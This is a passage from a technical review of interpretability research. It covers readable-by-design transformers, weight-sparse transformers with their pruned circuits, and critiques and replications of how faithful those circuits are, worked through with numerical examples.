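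Another experiment tested how much of the model's behaviour depends on the routing. The researchers made small changes to a sentence, such as replacing a word with a synonym, then ran the changed sentence with the original's routing weights. If the two predictions differed because the routing had changed, this should have brought them close together. For synonyms, the distance between them fell only from 0.113 to 0.109, and for abbreviations from 0.417 to 0.415. It fell most for punctuation changes, from 0.398 to 0.322. Most of the difference must have passed through the unlabelled values and the rest of the network.

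*Prototype Transformer* was accepted in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and its code is public. However, the team that built ProtoT ran all of these tests, and passing peer review doesn't mean the results have been replicated. Yordanov and colleagues recommend treating prototype labels as approximations.

### Values that read as detectors

ProtoT labels the routes that information takes but not the information itself. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, takes the opposite approach, keeping ordinary attention patterns and changing the values that the heads move. The simplest version passes each value through a sigmoid:

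$$V_h = \sigma(X W_v), \qquad O_h = A_h V_h$$

Here $X$ contains the token vectors and $A_h$ is the attention pattern. Every value now lies between 0 and 1, so a channel can work as a detector, with 1 meaning a feature is present at a token and 0 meaning it is absent. If a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a channel's values there are 1, 0 and 1, the head outputs 0.7, which is the share of its attention that went to tokens with the feature.

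The matrix that carries this output into the residual stream is unconstrained. Oskin first tried tying it to the vocabulary so that people could read the output as words, but the heads learned a constant that reproduced overall word frequencies. The design therefore makes what a channel detects readable, but not what it writes.

The feed-forward layer comes from a companion paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026). It uses fuzzy sets, in which an item can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. The layer computes two banks of detectors and combines them:

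$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x), \qquad h = [\,A \odot B\,;\; A \odot (1-B)\,]$$

Each unit in the first half of $h$ represents "A and B", and its counterpart in the second half represents "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the two units have values of 0.18 and 0.72. Other units, called quantifiers, estimate whether or how often a feature has occurred earlier in the text, with a learned rate of forgetting. A second version of the attention heads applies the same "and" and "and not" operations to their values.

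A sigmoid alone doesn't make a useful detector, since it can hover around 0.5. Oskin therefore adds up to two penalties during training:

- Sparsity, proportional to $v$, pushes every value towards 0.
- Crispness, proportional to $v(1-v)$, pushes each value towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer.

Both penalties together worked best for the simple sigmoid heads but were too strong for the "A and B" heads, because the combination already requires two detectors to be on at once. With both penalties, the detectors in the "A and B" heads were above 0.9 less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 19 percent with the crispness penalty alone.

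### What "selective" measures

Oskin counts a channel as selective if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across tokens is at least 0.003. The variance threshold is low, since a channel that is on for 3 tokens in 1,000 and off for the rest almost meets it. Neither criterion measures whether the tokens that activate a channel are related in meaning, so a channel that switched on for an arbitrary tenth of the vocabulary would pass easily.

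When Oskin changed only the attention layers, 38 to 62 percent of value channels were selective by this measure, depending on the design and the penalties. The share increased with depth. Oskin named individual channels by their strongest examples, such as "body, mind, love, point, idea", and judged that about half had a clear interpretation.

The complete models combine the "and" and "and not" heads with the new feed-forward layer. They have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. Only 25 or 50 percent of their feed-forward units are named operations. The rest are ordinary GELU units, which Oskin kept because training became unstable with too few of them. Under crispness alone, the regime Oskin considers most readable, 25 percent of the feed-forward detectors were selective in the first model and 11 percent in the second. About 70 percent in each barely varied with the input,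 so most of the named operations combine nearly constant values.

After one pass through the training data, these models performed about as well as an ordinary transformer. After a second pass, they did worse than the ordinary transformer on two standard tests, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair (BLiMP).

| Model after two passes | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
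|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27.5% | 78.1 | 82.3% |
| 25% named units | 26.4% | 98.2 | 80.9% |
| 50% named units | 26.2% | 94.6 | 79.3% |

Oskin reads this as parity because each result comes from a single training run. One run can't establish such a small difference in accuracy. But all six comparisons favour the ordinary model, and the readable model's perplexity is 21 to 26 percent higher, which is a reason to suspect that making units readable worsens performance.

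Mixing readable (sigmoid) heads with ordinary ones can also fail. Training diverged with nine sigmoid heads and three ordinary ones per layer, but succeeded with six of each and with twelve sigmoid heads. In the failed run, the computation had shifted to the ordinary heads, which nobody could read. Many sigmoid heads in the early layers were stuck at 0 or 1, and the ordinary heads there wrote vectors 100 to 200 times as large.

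### Reading the word "worst"

Oskin's main example is the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", for which the model gives "worst" a probability of 0.83 as the next word. Direct logit attribution shows that the largest contributors to the logit for "worst" include a layer-11 unit that promotes "most", "greatest" and "best", and a layer-8 unit that promotes "not", "instead" and "less". Oskin names these units superlative and negation, and interprets "worst" as the intersection of the two.

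The network only adds the two units' contributions to the logit, so the intersection is part of the interpretation rather than the computation. Each unit is also named for the words it promotes, and the operation inside it may look quite different. For example, the superlative unit computes "A and not B", where both A and B respond to determiners, words such as "the" and "this". Although the exact operation is known, Oskin doesn't claim to understand why it produces superlatives.

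The sentence is also the famous opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, so the model may have memorised it. An ordinary transformer gives the same answer, and its feed-forward blocks also promote superlatives and negative words. Switching off the negation unit could test the proposed explanation by showing whether "worst" becomes less likely, both here and in less familiar sentences with a similar contrast. *Legible-by-Construction* leaves such edits to future work, so its names for units are based on examples and on the words the units promote.

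### A penalty for constant detectors

Oskin traced the many constant channels to the crispness penalty. For a channel with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v)$$

A detector that is on for half of all tokens and off for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A channel stuck at 0 also has a penalty of 0, and is easier to learn. Once the channel is stuck, the sigmoid has almost no gradient to move it away from 0.

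To fix this, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) adds a further penalty on channels whose variance falls below 0.003. It also lets each feed-forward unit blend its set operation with GELU in a learned proportion. Together, these changes made 78 percent of feed-forward detectors and 50 percent of attention channels selective.

That rise is less impressive than it looks, because the new penalty uses the same threshold as the measure of success. Most channels settle just above the threshold, and Oskin warns that the count can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints of one training run. The units are also no longer pure set operations, since GELU makes up about a fifth of each blend on average. Only 38.7 percent of the feed-forward units promote words from a category that people can name, so many channels switch cleanly on and off without anyone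 knowing what they represent.

This second paper does include edits. Oskin reports that in deep layers they were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to ordinary neurons, and that one can target a combination such as "A and B" at a single unit. Local edits change little else in the model, which is useful for anyone who wants to avoid side effects. But a unit with the wrong name could still be easy to edit locally, so locality does not show that the name is right.

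Oskin is the sole author of both papers and used a single random seed throughout. The papers therefore can't show whether a second training run would produce the same detectors, let alone whether another group would give them the same names.

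## Weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over their circuits

Oskin's designs change what a unit computes but leave the weight matrices dense. In a dense transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Even a well-labelled neuron therefore has thousands of connections, and someone tracing a computation has to decide which ones matter.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, which removes most of the connections. They then looked for circuits among the remaining weights. (The first author is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao who led the survey in the first section.)

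### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, and all were trained on Python code generated by versions of GPT-4. After each training step, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.090, −0.005, 0.012, 0.011), and a quota of two nonzero weights. It becomes (0.090, 0, 0.012, 0). The next training step still updates all four weights. If that update lowers the third weight to 0.010 and raises the fourth from 0 to 0.011, the fourth is kept and the third is set to zero. Training can therefore keep changing which connections exist.

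The quota initially allows every weight in the matrix and usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activation values at each point.

The quota is meant to discourage superposition. A dense model can spread a concept over 50 neurons without needing extra weights, whereas a sparse model has to use some of its limited weights for each neuron. One table in the model stays dense. It adds a fixed score for each possible pair of consecutive tokens, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other, and its entries are easy to interpret.

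### Twenty tasks and a pruning algorithm

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. For example, it must close a string with a single or double quote, or close a list with one bracket or two. In another task, it sees a variable defined as a set or a string and must later continue with `.add` or `+=`.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads that make up the indirect-object circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel (a single coordinate) of a head's queries, keys or values, or one point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit with 3 nodes and 2 edges.

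The pruning algorithm gives every node a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. It replaces each node's activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the pretraining data. Deleting a node is therefore mean ablation. The algorithm trains the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, while the model's weights stay fixed. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token.

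The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. To reach it with as few nodes as possible, the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final logits, and acknowledge that they don't know whether this is justified in general.

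At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank its circuits and made it better at predicting code.

### Closing a string

The quote task uses code such as `print("hello`, which should continue with `")` rather than `')`. The opening bracket and quote form a single token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

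1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it distinguishes the two types.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is constant and positive, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the type to the last token, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

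Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax gives the quote a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or about 0.94. If the value that encodes quote type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs about +0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one. The attention pattern is informative here because the circuit also specifies what the head moves and how the model uses it.

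The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without starting from the task. They also checked their labels on the full training distribution and found that only some of the nodes they examined kept a single meaning outside the task.

The constant query is itself a simplification, which they tested on all the training data. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it entirely raised the loss by 0.000147. The approximation therefore works well but isn't exact.

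### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

The correct way to close a list depends on whether it is nested inside another list. Each `[` token activates a detector in a layer-2 head. That head's query is almost zero, so it attends about equally to all earlier tokens and outputs the detector's average value, which measures nesting depth. A layer-4 head uses this measure as its query and compares the attention score with a fixed sink. Attention shifts away from the sink only when the depth is large enough, and the model then predicts `]]`.

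An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that a flat list begins with one bracket and a nested list with two. After 10 tokens, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so we would expect the model to wrongly close the list with a single bracket.

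Gao and colleagues found this failure in the unpruned model, where it closely followed the activation of the depth channel. They also used the description to construct a different attack, a code comment containing unmatched open brackets. The comment raises the average, and it made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

These predictions are some of the best evidence for any circuit discussed so far, because they concern inputs unlike those used for pruning and the failure on long lists occurred with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in the same way, though small models could fail for other reasons.

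The researchers spent about a day of manual work on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had chosen because they looked simple. For the bracket counter, they removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. One removed part seemed to amplify the depth signal, so they tested whether a linear function of the earlier signal could replace it. The replacement raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per token, while simply deleting the part raised it by 0.004.

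Even the simplified counter would be hard to find without knowing the task. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

The circuit for variable types is only partly understood. One attention head copies the name of a variable, such as `current`, to the place where the code defines it as a set or a string. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that definition and retrieve the type.

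### Necessity and the limits of mean ablation

All these circuits are sufficient in the sense that they still perform the task after mean ablation of everything else. When Gao and colleagues instead deleted the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the task loss became much worse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, accordingly describes the quote circuit as sufficient and necessary.

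This check rules out a circuit that could do the task but that the full model never uses. It is a weak check on individual nodes, because deleting 12 nodes together will break the model even if only one of them is essential. It also cannot show that the nodes left after pruning do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one.

The researchers did not claim that the circuits were completely faithful. Causal scrubbing, the stricter standard they have in mind, requires that any two values with supposedly the same meaning can be swapped, and that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on real data. The circuits do not consistently pass the swapping test, partly because some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. In early experiments, the requirement for irrelevant nodes was also much harder to meet than mean ablation.

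They defended mean ablation by arguing that putting a model in an unnatural state should damage its performance far more often than improve it, so the method would tend to make circuits look larger than they are. They also preferred it to patching between paired prompts. Both prompts use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the set-or-string circuit that copies the name.

### Bridges to dense models and the cost of sparsity

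Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain ordinary ones, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. Before each attention and feed-forward block, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training penalises translation errors, as well as any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

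A researcher can then edit the dense model through a node they understand in the sparse one. If the node's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,g$$

where $g$ is the bridge's direction for that node, up to a correction for scale, and $s$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. In a 4-layer dense model, changing the quote type from double to single this way sharply raised the probability of a single quote. A second edit targeted a node for lines that should end in a colon. After `return True`, it made a colon more likely and a new line less likely, but the effect was weaker.

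Both edits shifted the dense model's behavior the predicted way, so the bridges had found directions that affect that behavior. But the paper tested only two cases and calls them preliminary, and they do not show that the dense model computes those values with the same circuit as the sparse model.

Bridges matter because weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units designed for solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of them. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero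 weights without losing interpretability.

In a forum summary of the paper, Leo Gao (leogao 2025) wrote that the main aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper suggests training bridged sparse models on narrow but important subjects such as deception, but nobody had tried this when the paper appeared.

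### Circuits for tasks that the model does not do

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication with a warning about the pruning algorithm. He trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, a simplified indirect-object task, and choosing a full stop or a question mark.

The main result held on the two pronoun tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, and Drori then tested whether they described the original models.

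First he turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the correct next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model trained on stories would behave this way, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still small, and a researcher who didn't know the task was nonsense could easily have accepted the circuit.

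Pruning can itself produce behaviour, because choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training. Earlier studies found that just selecting parts of a randomly weighted network can give good results on image tasks. A low loss after pruning may therefore come from the selection rather than from anything the model learned.

On the real pronoun task, one circuit lacked a mechanism that the model used. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over all tokens gave almost the same information as attending to the name.

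Other nodes responded to different inputs in the pruned and full models. In one indirect-object circuit, a node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another node identified questions in a pruned model but not in the full one. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

The most damaging result concerns new prompts. In Drori's version of the indirect-object task, the model sees a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue with "him", which refers to Leo. He pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, and two rules fit those prompts equally well:

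| Names | Correct pronoun | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Samuel | him | him | her |

The largest model was right 89 percent of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, where the full model was usually right. The rule that pruning found also depended on the random starting point.

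### What the replication does and does not undermine

Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight he thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. His results therefore don't show how often the OpenAI team's own circuits are wrong. He also stressed that the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm and leave open whether sparse training is a good idea.

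They weaken the argument that unnatural states should mostly hurt performance. That may be true when deletions are chosen at random, but the pruning algorithm searches for deletions that help. The 16-fold difference is the paper's most vulnerable claim because it depends on automatic pruning with task loss as the criterion. It may hold up under a better test, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

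The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because its failure on long lists appeared in the unpruned model. The quote circuit had less evidence of this kind, although Gao and colleagues also used activation patching to check their descriptions of individual nodes.

### Normalisation and deletions that cancel

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before each block and before the logits are computed. Deleting most nodes makes the stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left.

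Suppose the stream has a length of 10 at the end of the full model, and 20 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer. Their total of 4 becomes 0.4 after division by 10. If only five of those nodes remain and the stream shrinks to a length of 2, their total of 1 becomes 0.5 after division by 2, a larger effect than all 20 nodes had in the full model.

Drori blocked this shortcut by making each normalisation step divide by the number it would have used in the full model. The circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they did better in the biggest model but worse in a smaller one, so freezing the normalisation is not enough to make circuits faithful.

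Deletions can also help by cancelling one another's effects. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, replied to Drori that they had seen the same problem there. Suppose node A adds 4 to the logit for "is" and node B subtracts 4. The full model has no preference for "is", but deleting only B creates one.

The proposed remedy is to delete different combinations of the components outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. If B is irrelevant, the circuit should work whether or not B is present. A random test would leave B in place in about half the runs, and in those runs the preference for "is" would vanish. An adversarial test searches for the combination of deletions that damages the circuit most, which in this case is one that leaves B in place.

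An adversary that can choose different deletions for each input can also break a faithful circuit, by exploiting small random effects. The researcher therefore requires it to use one set of deletions for a whole batch of texts. The method comes from parameter decomposition, and the exchange with Drori includes no test of it on weight-sparse circuits.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time instead of pruning the model, and didn't choose a task in advance. For each weight they sampled from the feed-forward blocks, they measured which predictions in ordinary text changed without it. A language model then looked at the most affected places and wrote short Python functions describing when the weight matters. One function's rule was that the current token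 is `import` or `from`.

To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Let $L_0$ be the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when rule $f$ decides where to restore it. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401. This recovers 75 percent of the increase, which is exactly the minimum required. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover at most 25 percent. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes empty rules such as "always".

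They tested the released OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The strictest test repeated the measurement on ten new samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high:

| Model | Rule works on the text it came from | Rule works on new text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
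| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), the abstract of the conference version, gives only the figures for a single test on new text. The figures from the stricter tests are lower, but they show a wider gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's pair is the fairest comparison, because the other two models also differ in architecture and training data.

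Some of the gap arises because many weights in a dense model have effects too small to measure reliably, so a rule for such a weight can pass or fail by chance. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. Changing the language model that wrote the rules also shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

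The method can reveal detail that a neuron's label omits. One neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect numbers, but it has nine nonzero input weights, and separate ones respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. A weight in the quote-closing circuit depends on context, lowering the probability of a closing quote while the string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect, while one that could also use the preceding eight tokens scored 0.83.

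Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also cover only simple patterns in nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to any reference to a person would count as uninterpretable unless a list of words happened to capture the pattern. Still, this result is better evidence for sparse training than circuit size is, because it can't have come from a search over large sets of deletions.

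### Fewer connections without fewer parts

Counting edges can make a sparse model look simpler than it is. In a dense model, 10 neurons that all read from the same 10 channels have 100 edges. A sparse model with one tenth of those weights has 10 edges, even if its computation involves all the same neurons and channels.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this effect in image classifiers. Zhang set 70 or 90 percent of the weights in trained models to zero, rather than training the models with sparse weights from the start. Zhang then used a version of the OpenAI pruning algorithm to find the circuit behind each of 100 image classes.

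Two of its changes respond to Drori's criticisms. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Each normalisation step also had to divide by a number at least as large as in the full model, so that deleting nodes could not amplify the remaining ones. Zhang also trimmed the circuits until they all matched their models equally well.

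The circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's when 70 percent of the model's weights were removed, and about a ninth as many when 90 percent were removed. But they used slightly more nodes, between 15.6 and 15.9 percent of the total, compared with 15.0 percent in the dense model. Individual neurons and autoencoder features were also no more specific to one class than in the dense model. Without the normalisation limit, the sparse models' circuits could have looked smaller.

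The circuits did locate weights that matter to the classes. Zhang started with a model that had 70 percent of its weights removed and had not been retrained, then restored the missing weights inside one class's circuit. With one of the two pruning methods, this reversed 93 percent of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 percent.

The study doesn't contradict the OpenAI results, because a network trained with few connections may end up organised differently from one whose connections are removed later. Zhang suggests this explanation but did not train a sparse image model to test it. Drori also counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse-trained models on two of his three tasks, though he used the pruning method he criticised.

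### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Two other groups looked for sparse circuits without paying for sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a finished model's dense weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse ones, $A$ and $B$. An input $h$ then passes through a set of intermediate units:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

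Unit $i$ reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in column $A_{:,i}$ and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in row $B_{i,:}$. Researchers can ablate it as they would a neuron.

The factors needed less than 1 percent of the data used to train transcoders of equal accuracy, and the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections. The method worked on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2 small, it replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once, after some further training of the nonzero values.

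As with transcoders, the circuit belongs to an approximation of the model. Yan and colleagues tested circuits by mean-ablating all the other units, so the effects of some deletions could still cancel out. But they chose the units with the highest estimated effects instead of training switches to lower the loss, which makes their method less able to construct a mechanism that the model lacks.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons of an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B give circuits as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness under mean ablation.

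Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the feed-forward block's output, after the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect eliminated the remaining difference.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made it name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. The labels sometimes failed, since changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

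These results weaken the case for sparse training if the aim is only to find a small set of neurons. The case is stronger if the aim is also to find a small set of connections between them. On the verb task, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, whereas the quote circuit in the sparse model has 9. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but 100,000 edges are too many for a person to draw by hand. The neuron circuits may also share the problem that Drori found. The researcher who proposed adversarial ablation suspected that deletions whose effects cancel out also affect recent work on neurons, but had not checked.
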